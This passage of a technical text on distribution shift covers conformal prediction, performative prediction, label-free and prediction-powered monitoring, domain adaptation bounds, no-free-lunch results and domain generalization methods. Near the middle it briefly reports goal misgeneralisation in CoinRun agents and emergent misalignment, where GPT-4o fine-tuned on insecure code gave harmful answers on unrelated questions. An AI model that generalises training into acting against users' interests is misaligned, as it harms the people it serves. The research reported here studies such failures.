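This 90% is an average over P. Coverage could be 93% by day and 60% by night, in which case it would fall to 83% at a site with 30% night images. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas extended the method to covariate shift by giving each score its importance weight. Each night score gets a weight of 3.3 and each day score 0.77, and we look for the value with 90% of the total weight below it. The total also includes the new input's own weight, as if its score were infinitely high.

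The 90% guarantee holds again under Q if the weights are exact, but with estimated weights, coverage can fall below 90% by an amount that depends on their error. When the new input has more than a tenth of the total weight, the set includes every possible label. This is uninformative but safe, since it happens when the old data contain too few similar examples.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 for data that arrive over time and may shift in any way. It requires the correct label after each prediction. Let α be the target miss rate, say 10%, and let α_t be the miss rate that the method uses to build the set at step t. After each step, update it by

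α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T steps, the total change in α_t equals γT times the difference between the target and the actual miss rate. But α_t cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the set contains every label and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. The total change is therefore bounded, and

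|actual miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

If α_1 is also 10%, the margin is 1.8 points after 10,000 steps, but a useless 18 points after 1,000. The result requires no assumptions about the data, so it also covers concept shift.

The guarantee concerns only the long-run average. A method that returned the set of all labels nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also satisfy it. Coverage at night may stay poor as long as coverage on day images is high enough to compensate. The method also cannot help when labels arrive too late or never. Weighted conformal prediction needs no new labels, but it assumes covariate shift and requires good weights.

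### When predictions change the data

Every correction above assumes that the model does not affect Q, but sometimes the model's predictions cause the shift, as with the forecasts of network congestion. Retraining on the new data does not necessarily fix the problem, because the retrained model changes the data again.

Suppose a road would have a delay of 20 minutes if nobody avoided it, and each minute of predicted delay diverts enough drivers to remove 0.6 minutes of actual delay. A prediction of 20 minutes then produces a delay of 8. A model retrained on that result predicts 8, which produces a delay of 15.2. Further retraining gives delays of 10.9 and 13.5, and the delays approach 12.5, where the prediction matches the delay that results from it. If drivers react twice as strongly, a prediction of 20 removes the delay entirely, the retrained model predicts no delay, and everyone returns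 to the road. The delay then alternates between 0 and 20 minutes indefinitely, and collecting more data in each round does not stop this.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt studied this problem under the name performative prediction. They proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss has a suitable shape. The resulting model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, but a different model might produce data on which its own loss is lower still.

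Acting on a model's predictions can also distort the labels used to check it. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors prevent 60 of these cases. The records then show only 20 correct alarms out of 100, so a useful model looks poor. A model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk to similar patients if they were left untreated.

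A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so their labels are missing from its data. One remedy is to approve a small random share of them. If the bank approves 2% of those it would otherwise reject, each of these loans represents 50 applicants and gets a weight of 50. These weights are exact because the bank chose the probabilities itself. However, the bank loses money on the bad loans, and the estimate will be noisy if it approves few loans this way.

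### Monitoring a released model

Checking for shift repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on fresh data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. A monitor also has to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, preferably with few labeled examples.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method based on disagreement between models. If several models fit the training data about equally well but give different answers on new inputs, the training data did not determine the correct answers for those inputs. D3M trains one network with a probability distribution over its final-layer weights and samples many alternative sets of predictions from it. For each batch of familiar data, it records the highest rate at which any of these sets disagrees with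 the main model's predictions. It then raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate on a new batch exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded rates.

The experiments compared D3M with other methods on three shifts known to make models worse: heart-disease data from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and tissue images from different hospitals. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that each method detected from 50 unlabelled examples, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

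| Method | Heart disease | New CIFAR-10 test set | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier telling old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Kernel two-sample test | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron (earlier disagreement method) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The new CIFAR-10 images look almost the same as the old ones, and a classifier trained to tell them apart detected the shift no more often than false alarms alone would produce. The two methods based on disagreement, Detectron and D3M, detected it most of the time. D3M's main advantage over Detectron is that it doesn't need access to the training data after the model is released, which matters for medical records. However, D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart-disease data.

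Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed almost as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed clearly worse on older patients, and D3M detected the drop. Their proof that disagreement corresponds to higher error assumes that the labelling rule has not changed and that the inputs have not shifted too far. If the labelling rule has changed, the sampled models may all agree and be wrong.

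A few labels remove the need for that assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the unlabelled data and a small labelled sample to correct the second model's bias. Suppose the second model's labels give the deployed model an error rate of 7.0% on the unlabelled images and 7.2% on the labelled sample. The true labels give 9.6% on the labelled sample, so the corrected estimate is 7.0 + (9.6 − 7.2) = 9.4%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is, though a better one makes it more precise.

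One monitor computes a lower bound on the model's average error since release and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. The bound holds at all times simultaneously, so people can check it as often as they like without increasing the false-alarm rate. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the data shift.

In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples, and the total allowance for false alarms was 25%. On images with gradually increasing noise, the true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled examples raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised none during the experiment. For a language model facing harder questions from step 200 onwards, the average error crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor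 raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only method at about step 530. With GPT-4.1, the strongest labelling model tried, the monitor raised its alarm at about step 450.

The unlabelled data saved some time, but most of the delay remained. Part of that delay comes from averaging over the whole period since release, which dilutes a recent failure with earlier successes. The guarantee also requires the labelled examples to be random draws from the current data. A bank that has labels only for the loans it approved, or a hospital that reviews only flagged patients, does not meet this condition. To meet it, they would have to choose at random which cases to label.

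## Choosing an assumption when no correction is possible

The corrections for shift need either labels from the new source or old examples that resemble the new ones. Without either, people have to assume something about how the old data relate to the new.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example in which a network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. One rule that fits the data answers "cat" whenever the photo shows a cat. Another gives the same answers when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow. The second rule is "cat XOR pixel colour", where XOR (exclusive or) flips one yes-or-no value whenever the other is yes.

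Both rules have an error rate of 0% under P. If every photo in deployment has a yellow pixel, the plain cat rule still has an error rate of 0%, but the XOR rule has an error rate of 100%. A million more photos with red pixels would not distinguish the two rules, and importance weights can't help, because P never produces a yellow pixel. A network can also represent either rule about equally easily.

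Nobody seriously expects an image classifier to fail like this, so something besides the data must favour the cat rule. Aaronson and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" just as well as "emeralds are green". Goodman argued that we can't choose "green" for being simpler, because simplicity depends on vocabulary. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards".

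The same trick works on the photos. Suppose a program describes each photo by two features, the pixel colour and u, where u is "cat XOR pixel colour". The rule that uses u alone now fails, and the reliable rule needs both features. So the data cannot determine which rule to use, and neither can a preference for simplicity until someone has fixed the features. The choice comes from the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to select one rule over another when both fit the training data equally well.

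### A bound on the error in a new domain

A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained in one domain will work in another. For every model h in a class H, they proved that

error rate under Q ≤ error rate under P + ½ div(P, Q) + λ

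The divergence, div(P, Q), measures how much the disagreement between two models in H can change from P to Q. Two models' disagreement is the share of inputs on which they give different answers, and half the divergence is the largest gap between this share under P and under Q for any pair of models in H. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates under P and Q that a single model in H can achieve. If λ is large, no model in H does well in both domains, so there is little point in training on P to find one.

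To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. The error rate of h under Q is therefore at most the error rate of h* under Q plus the share of inputs from Q on which they disagree. That share is at most ½ div(P, Q) larger than the same share under P. The models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share under P is at most the sum of their error rates under P. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

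If a model has an error rate of 5% under P, half the divergence is 10 points and λ is 4%, its error rate under Q is at most 19%. The result does not require covariate shift, and the divergence can be estimated without labels, by searching for the pattern of disagreement that best separates old inputs from new ones. But the estimate needs a lot of data. With m unlabelled inputs from each domain and a class of VC dimension d, Ben-David and colleagues add a margin of

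4 √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

For lines in a plane, at 95% confidence, this term is 32 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each domain and 3.8 points with a million from each. λ has to be assumed, however much unlabelled data there is, because it depends on the labels under Q.

The bound can be useless even if we know every term. In the cat example, suppose H contains both the cat rule and the XOR rule. They agree on every photo from P and disagree on every photo from Q, so half the divergence is 100 points. The bound then allows an error rate of 100% for the cat rule, even though that rule makes no mistakes. Aaronson and colleagues say that the divergence is almost never small in the cases people care about. The bound is this large because it covers every model in H at once, and the XOR rule has an error rate of 100%. A tighter bound has to use information about which model the training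 returned.

A few labelled examples from Q reduce the penalty for the shift. If training gives weight α to the error on these examples and 1 − α to the error on those from P, the penalty shrinks to (1 − α)(½ div(P, Q) + λ). However, sampling error increases because the sample from Q is small.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a better algorithm could succeed under weaker assumptions. The learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. The bound shows that it can succeed when the divergence and λ are both small. Many methods instead assume covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same. The paper proves that this assumption cannot replace either a small divergence or a small λ, whatever the algorithm.

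To see why a small λ is necessary, take closely spaced points on a line and number them in order. P produces the odd-numbered points and Q the even-numbered ones. The models in H are thresholds, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only on the points between their cut-offs. That interval contains nearly the same fraction of the odd-numbered points as of the even-numbered ones, so the divergence is close to zero. The covariate shift assumption holds trivially because no point occurs in both domains.

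Suppose every odd point has the label 0. The even points could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Whether a point is odd or even plays the same role as the colour of the pixel.

Reweighting the old data towards Q can increase the error on Q. Suppose a learner predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. P is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9, while Q produces only inputs above 0.9. The best threshold under P is 0.7, so the learner predicts 0 for every input from Q. Weighting the data towards Q moves the threshold to 1, so it predicts 1 for all of them. This cuts the error rate on Q from 100% to 0% if the correct label is still 1, as it was under P, but raises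 it from 0% to 100% if the correct label is now 0. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, because the same inputs have different labels under P and Q. If P and Q instead occupy alternating points above 0.9, they share no inputs there and the assumption holds, but the learner has no more information than before.

Unlabelled inputs can still help under stronger assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which a learner needs no more labels from P than usual if it has enough unlabelled inputs from Q. However, the total number of examples it needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

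Doing slightly better than guessing is also weaker evidence that high accuracy is possible when there is a shift. Within one distribution, if a learner can always do slightly better than guessing, combining many of its models can bring the error rate as close to zero as we like. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* that this no longer follows when Q may differ from P. For instance, the training data might determine the correct label for only 60% of the inputs in use. A learner that gets those right and guesses between two labels on the rest will be right 80% of the time, and more data from P will not improve that.

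### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues add an assumption that the bound on a new domain lacks, namely that the correct rule is sparse, meaning that it uses few of the available features. Suppose that each input has n features and that the true rule f uses at most k of them. Consider only learned rules h that also use at most k. Let d be the VC dimension of the possible rules once we have fixed which k features they use. With

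m = Õ((d + k log n) / ε)

training examples, it is very likely that every such h that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε under P. It also has an error rate of at most ε under any Q with the same joint distribution of the features that f or h uses. The other features can change in any way at all. The symbol Õ hides a constant and a logarithmic factor.

Whether f and h agree on an input depends only on the features they use. If the distribution of those features stays the same, the share of inputs on which f and h disagree cannot change. The term k log n appears because we don't know which features matter, and there are at most n^k ways to choose them.

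With k = 3 and n = 1,000 yes-or-no features, there are about 166 million ways to choose three features and 256 possible rules for each choice, or about 43 billion rules in total. A rule with an error rate above 1% fits m independent examples with a probability below 0.99^m. By the union bound, about 2,750 examples are enough to rule out all such rules with 95% confidence. A million features would require about 4,800. The true rule and the learned one together use at most six features, so at least 994 of the original 1,000 may change completely between training and use.

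The match on the relevant features does not have to be exact. If every combination of their values that is common under Q is at least r times as common under P, the theorem still holds with roughly 1/r times as many examples. For example, if darkness is the only relevant feature that changes, and night images make up 9.1% of P and 30% of Q, then r is 0.30 and the number of examples needed rises from 2,750 to about 9,100.

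The match has to cover the features of both the learned rule and the true one. The XOR rule uses two features, so it is not allowed if k = 1. If k = 2, it is allowed and fits the training photos perfectly, but its guarantee covers only new photos with the same distribution of pixel colours. A developer who can read off which features h uses can at least compare them in old and new inputs, but nobody can do this for f. If the correct label also depends on a feature that never varied in training, h can fit every training example without using that feature, then fail when it changes.

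The theorem also takes the features as given, so Goodman's objection still applies to it. Aaronson and colleagues partly answer the objection with a second version, in which a rule may use a few weighted sums of the features instead of a few individual features, so rotating the coordinates makes no difference. This version needs more data, because the VC dimension can grow in proportion to n rather than log n. It also does not cover every redescription, since XOR is not a weighted sum, and a learner given u and the pixel colour would still prefer the wrong rule.

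They also tried sparsity on 2024 American census data. They trained a model on about 81,000 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on about 59,000 Texans. The data had 711 columns, of which 287 came from the features normally used for this task. A penalty on the weights controlled how many columns the model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

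| Columns used | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Almost nothing in the Californian results predicts the drop at the bottom of the Texan column. Sparsity probably explains only part of that drop. Texan accuracy fell by eight points between 604 and 702 columns, but the penalty also became 1,000 times weaker over that range, so the model could put much larger weights on the columns it already used. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association, because they measured how much each column changed on its own and could not check the joint match that the theorem requires.

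### Why every learner needs an assumption

The cat example involves only two rules, but the same problem arises with every rule that fits the data. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. For any algorithms A and B, A beats B on as many possible target rules as B beats A. This result, known as a no-free-lunch theorem, holds even if A chooses models by cross-validation (keeping the one with the lowest error on held-back data) and B keeps the one with the highest error.

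Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and the training set gives the labels of seven. The other three can be labelled in eight ways. Whatever a learner predicts for them, it gets all three right in one of the eight cases, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in one case. If all eight cases are equally likely, the learner gets half of these three labels right on average.

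Wolpert concluded that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together make a low error on unseen inputs likely. This is consistent with the classical guarantees. If every labelling is equally likely, the chance that any of 1,000 models fits 100 examples perfectly is less than 1 in 10^27, and the guarantee holds because such a fit is so rare. When one does occur, it is a coincidence, and the model is still right on only half of the unseen inputs.

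A good fit is therefore evidence only if some rules were more likely than others beforehand. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that in practice some are. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings can be shortened by k bits or more, so almost all problems drawn uniformly at random are patternless. They proved that when labels are random, a model saves at most about as many bits in encoding them as it takes to describe the model. On most of the real datasets they tried, however, neural networks compressed the labels to well below their original size, even counting the bits needed to describe the network.

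They also found that networks are biased towards simple patterns even in fields they were not designed for. They arranged columns of data on subjects such as airline delays as the pixels of small images, and trained a convolutional network, a design meant for photographs, to classify them. The network did well although neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and a compression bound accounted for most of its performance. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

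This is a good answer to the claim that no learner can be better than another. It helps less in choosing between the cat rule and the XOR rule, because both are extremely simple compared with a random labelling. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problems in their theorem from failures on out-of-distribution inputs. A preference for short descriptions favours the cat rule if the features are the natural ones. The XOR rule has to name one extra feature out of 1,000, which takes about ten bits, and halving a rule's weight for each bit makes it about 1,000 times less likely. But the same preference favours a shortcut whenever the shortcut is shorter than the correct rule.

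### How trained models have resolved the ambiguity

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called such cases underspecification. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The image classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on the usual test set, but their accuracy varied much more on corrupted images, such as pixelated ones. Models that looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina showed the same pattern on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. A larger test set from P would not have helped anyone pick the best of these models.

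Training several copies is therefore an easy check, but the copies share an inductive bias and may all learn the same wrong rule. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues found an example in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Running to the right doesn't require recognising a coin, so the simpler rule was the wrong one here. The sparsity theorem doesn't help either, because the true rule depends on the coin's position, and the distribution of that position had changed.

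The same ambiguity arises when developers fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further on a small dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples fitted both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (act against the user's interests). On selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the training data contained the same code but the requests said that the insecure code was for a security class.

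Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why models learned the broad rule rather than the narrow one, using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They could teach a model the narrow rule, but only by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. For a weight change of the same size, the broad rule fitted the training data better. A model's earlier training can make a rule easier to learn even if the rule sounds more complicated in English, so a developer cannot tell which rule is simplest for the model by reading the data alone.

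Developers can sometimes influence the choice without changing the answers in the data. Daniel Tan and colleagues, also in 2025, trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. When they removed it after training, the model answered in English, in capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training had less to change.

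A more direct remedy is to include examples on which the candidate rules disagree. If 0.1% of training photos had a yellow pixel, a set of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one, in which case the XOR rule would no longer fit all the data. A flexible network might memorise a single photo as an exception, so several would be safer. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. With photos it is harder to know what to vary, because each has thousands of pixels besides the one in the corner.

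## Training on several domains and counting how many are needed

Developers who don't know which feature to vary can collect training data from several domains and rely on the differences between them. Photos from ten cameras are unlikely to all have a red pixel in the same corner. A rule that works on all ten is more likely to work on an eleventh, but how much more likely depends on the number of domains and how the developers chose them.

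### Domains as the unit of sampling

We can treat domains as random draws. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, describe a meta-distribution (a distribution over distributions) that produces domains, each of which produces examples. They assume that the training domains and the new domain are i.i.d. draws from the meta-distribution. The theorems about averages then apply to the domains, with the number of domains as the sample size.

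Suppose that a model has an average accuracy of 84% at six hospitals, and that the accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the average is 8/√6, or 3.3 points, however many patients each hospital supplies. With k hospitals and m patients at each, the variance of the average is

(variance between hospitals)/k + (variance within hospitals)/(km)

and extra patients reduce only the second term. With 1,000 patients per hospital, that term is already negligible. An analyst who treated the 6,000 patients as independent would report a standard error of 0.47 points, seven times too small. This is the problem of grouped test questions again, with hospitals as the groups.

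Six hospitals are also too few for the usual multiplier of 1.96, which assumes that we know the standard deviation. Because we estimate it from six values, the multiplier rises to 2.57 and the margin for the average to 8.4 points. For a single new hospital, the margin is 2.57 × 8 × √(1 + 1/6), or 22 points, if the accuracies are roughly normal. So even with an average of 84%, accuracy at a seventh hospital could plausibly be 62%.

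A hospital may care less about the average than about whether the model will be acceptable on its own patients. Say a domain passes if the model's error rate there is below some limit. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of new domains would pass, we need to test 59 domains and have all of them pass, because 0.95^59 is 4.8%. This is the 3/n rule with domains in place of trials. If one domain fails, we need to test 93 in total. If all six hospitals pass, we can be 95% confident only that no more than 39% of new hospitals would fail.

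These figures are valid only if the tested hospitals are drawn at random from those that will use the model. Hospitals that volunteer their data may have newer equipment or better records than the rest.

### How many domains a learner needs

The figure of 59 applies to a model that was not fitted to those domains. If a learner instead chooses from 1,000 models and keeps one that passes on every training domain, then by the union bound it needs 194 domains to rule out, with 95% confidence, every model that fails on more than 5% of domains. With 2^1000 models, it would need about 13,600 domains.

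*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) extended this to infinite classes. The learner must return a model with an error rate of at most τ on nearly every domain, seen or unseen. A low average error rate is not enough, because a model that averages 25% might be perfect at three quarters of hospitals and always wrong at the rest.

Dwork and colleagues' only assumption about how the domains are related is that some rule in the hypothesis class H works acceptably on all of them. With a limit τ of 30% and a margin α of 5 percentage points, this rule must have an error rate of at most about 25% on every domain, though other rules may do better on particular ones. This is like assuming a small λ in the bound for a single new domain, but it applies to the whole population of domains.

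H shatters a set of domains if, however we divide the set into two groups, some model in H has an error rate below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. The domain shattering dimension, G, is the size of the largest set that H can shatter. It is a VC dimension with domains in place of examples and "pass" or "fail" in place of labels.

The learner chooses the model whose highest error rate on any training domain is lowest. If it has enough examples from each of n domains, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of domains on which this model exceeds the limit is at most of order

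(G log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

The proof compares the training domains with an imaginary second sample of domains and counts the possible patterns of passes and failures, as the VC argument counts patterns of labels. Error rates between τ − α and τ count as neither a pass nor a failure, and allowing for them adds a logarithmic factor. Dwork and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound, though for a slightly stricter limit and a slightly larger family of domains.

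They then proved that G is at most O(d log(1/α)), where d is the ordinary VC dimension. If H shatters k domains, it contains 2^k models, and any two of them differ in error rate by more than α on at least one domain. About k/α² examples from each domain are enough to reveal these differences, so the models must produce 2^k different labellings of roughly k²/α² examples. A class of VC dimension d can label n examples in at most (en/d)^d ways, so k cannot be much larger than d log(1/α). Cutting the margin α from 5 points to 1 raises log(1/α) only from 3.0 to 4.6, so the margin has little effect on the bound.

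Any class that is learnable on one domain is therefore learnable across domains if it contains an acceptable rule. G can also be far smaller than d, and it is at most 1 if no model's error rate differs by more than α between any two domains. But Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that G is generally difficult to compute, so a developer can't use the formula to decide how many hospitals to recruit.

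Without a margin, the guarantee can disappear. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies models that output a set of possible labels and either pass or fail at a single threshold. The researchers proved that linear rules with two or more features can shatter any number of domains, so no number of training domains can guarantee that every such rule performs similarly on new ones. This is consistent with the bound of Dwork and colleagues, which also grows without limit as α approaches zero. Tsibulsky and colleagues recovered a guarantee by assuming that the inputs for each label are normally distributed, with the same covariance in every domain except for a scaling factor.

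They also measured how many unseen domains pass in practice, counting a domain as a pass if the model recognised at least 90% of the examples of every label. With an ordinary network trained on all the data together, 71% of unseen locations passed in a wildlife dataset, 63% of unseen patients in a tumour dataset and only 8% of unseen combinations of region and year in a satellite dataset. In the wildlife dataset, the median location had a recognition rate of 99% even for its worst label, yet 29% of locations failed.

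During training, their own method gives more weight to any domain and label below the target, while keeping the sets small. It raised the three pass rates to 82%, 71% and 72%, with an average of at most 1.1 labels per set. The tumour result may not carry over to new hospitals, because the researchers sampled patients rather than hospitals. The 43 patients came from only five hospitals, so an unseen patient could come from a hospital already in the training data.

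### Three training objectives

A learner can combine data from k domains in several ways. R_e(h) denotes the average loss of model h on the training examples from domain e.

- **Pooled training** minimises the average loss over all examples. Its standard name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If every domain supplies equally many examples, the objective is the average of the R_e(h).
- **Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO)** minimises the largest R_e(h).
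- **Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** looks for features of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain, and minimises the total loss subject to that condition.

Pooled and group-robust training can choose different models even with unlimited data. Dwork and colleagues compare a rule with a 30% error rate on every domain to one with 0% on half the domains and 50% on the rest. Pooled training picks the second rule because its average error rate is lower, at 25%, while group DRO picks the first because its worst error rate on any domain is lower. If the error rate on each domain must not exceed 30%, the second rule fails on half the domains.

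Group DRO also protects against changes in the mixture of the training domains. A model's error rate on any mixture is a weighted average of its error rates on the separate domains, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. This bound does not apply to domains outside those mixtures. Li and colleagues add that considering every mixture can make decisions too cautious, because the method gives little control over how cautious it is.

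A large network can reduce its loss on every training domain almost to zero, which leaves little difference between the domains for group DRO to reduce. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who applied the method to neural networks in 2019, found that it needed stronger regularisation than usual to improve results on the worst-performing group.

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM in 2019 and illustrated it with ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. A model trained on the pooled training domains relies on colour, because it predicts the training labels better than shape does.

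IRM is meant to reject colour because colour's reliability varies between domains. A classifier that uses colour should be 90% confident in one training domain and 80% in the other, so no single colour classifier is optimal in both. A classifier that uses shape should be 75% confident everywhere. In practice, IRM adds a penalty that is large if scaling the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in any one domain.

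In 2021, Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed why this can fail with few domains. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each of two misleading features equals the label times some strength, plus noise with the same variance everywhere. The strengths are 3 and 1 at hospital A, and 1 and 3 at hospital B, so the sum of the features has a strength of 4 at both. A classifier that uses this sum alongside the reliable features is therefore optimal at both hospitals and has a lower training loss than one that ignores it. At a third hospital, where the strengths are −1 and −3, the sum has a strength of −4 and tends to indicate the wrong label.

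With r misleading features, the learner can choose r weights, and each training domain adds one equation that the weights must satisfy for the weighted sum to look invariant. If there are no more domains than misleading features, the equations generally have a solution that uses them. If the third hospital had been in the training data, the weights would have had to be zero for the sum to have the same strength at all three. Linear IRM therefore needs more domains than misleading features, and an image may have thousands of these. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can fail even with more domains, because a model can meet IRM's condition near the training data and behave like a pooled model elsewhere.

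### Domains that are too few or too similar

The shortage of domains is a problem for every method, not just IRM. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proves that in the worst case, any learner needs on the order of 1/ε² training domains to get within ε of the best possible error rate, even with unlimited data from each. This is because, when domains can disagree about the right label for an input, each domain is like a single coin toss, and the learner has to estimate which label is more common.

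This rate is worse than the one Dwork and colleagues found, where the share of failing domains shrinks roughly as one over the number of domains, but the two results concern different goals. Dwork and colleagues assume that one rule is acceptable on every domain and count the domains where the learned rule fails. Because Wang and colleagues allow domains to contradict each other, they instead compare the learned rule's average error with the lowest possible average error.

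They also trained models on ColoredMNIST with between 2 and 192 domains. For each domain, they chose at random how often colour agreed with the label, from 0% to 100% of the time, and they tested on a domain where it did so half the time.

| Training domains | Pooled | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 72.2% | 66.9% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

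The best possible accuracy from shape alone is 75%. The law of large numbers probably explains much of the improvement. With four random domains, the average reliability of colour typically lies about 14 percentage points from 50%, and with 192 domains only about 2, so colour becomes nearly useless in the pooled data. This would not happen if colour agreed with the label in most domains of the population. The researchers left each method at its default settings, which may have hurt IRM most. Runs with more domains probably also used more images in total.

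A few very different domains can be more useful than a few similar ones. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, point out that a shortage of domains explains why models fail but not why pooled training sometimes succeeds with only a few. They trained models on two ColoredMNIST domains and tested them on a third, where colour agreed with the label 10% of the time. When colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, pooled training was 28.3% accurate on the test domain. When they changed the 80% to 50%, its accuracy rose to 49.5%, and IRM's rose from 15.2% to 57.4%.

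The first change in the data reduces the average reliability of colour from 85% to 70%, just below the 75% for shape. An ideal pooled learner would therefore rely on shape instead of colour and be right 75% of the time on every domain. The actual network did no better than guessing, perhaps because shape was only slightly more reliable than colour and the network could not always identify the digit with certainty. So the greater difference helped but did not produce a usable model. Zheng and Teng used only synthetic data, and their theorems require more than three domains, so the two-domain experiment does not test them directly.

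### DomainBed and later comparisons

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of special methods for training on several domains, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed from seven image datasets, each with three to six domains. They compared pooled training with eight special methods under the same conditions, holding out one domain at a time and training on the others.

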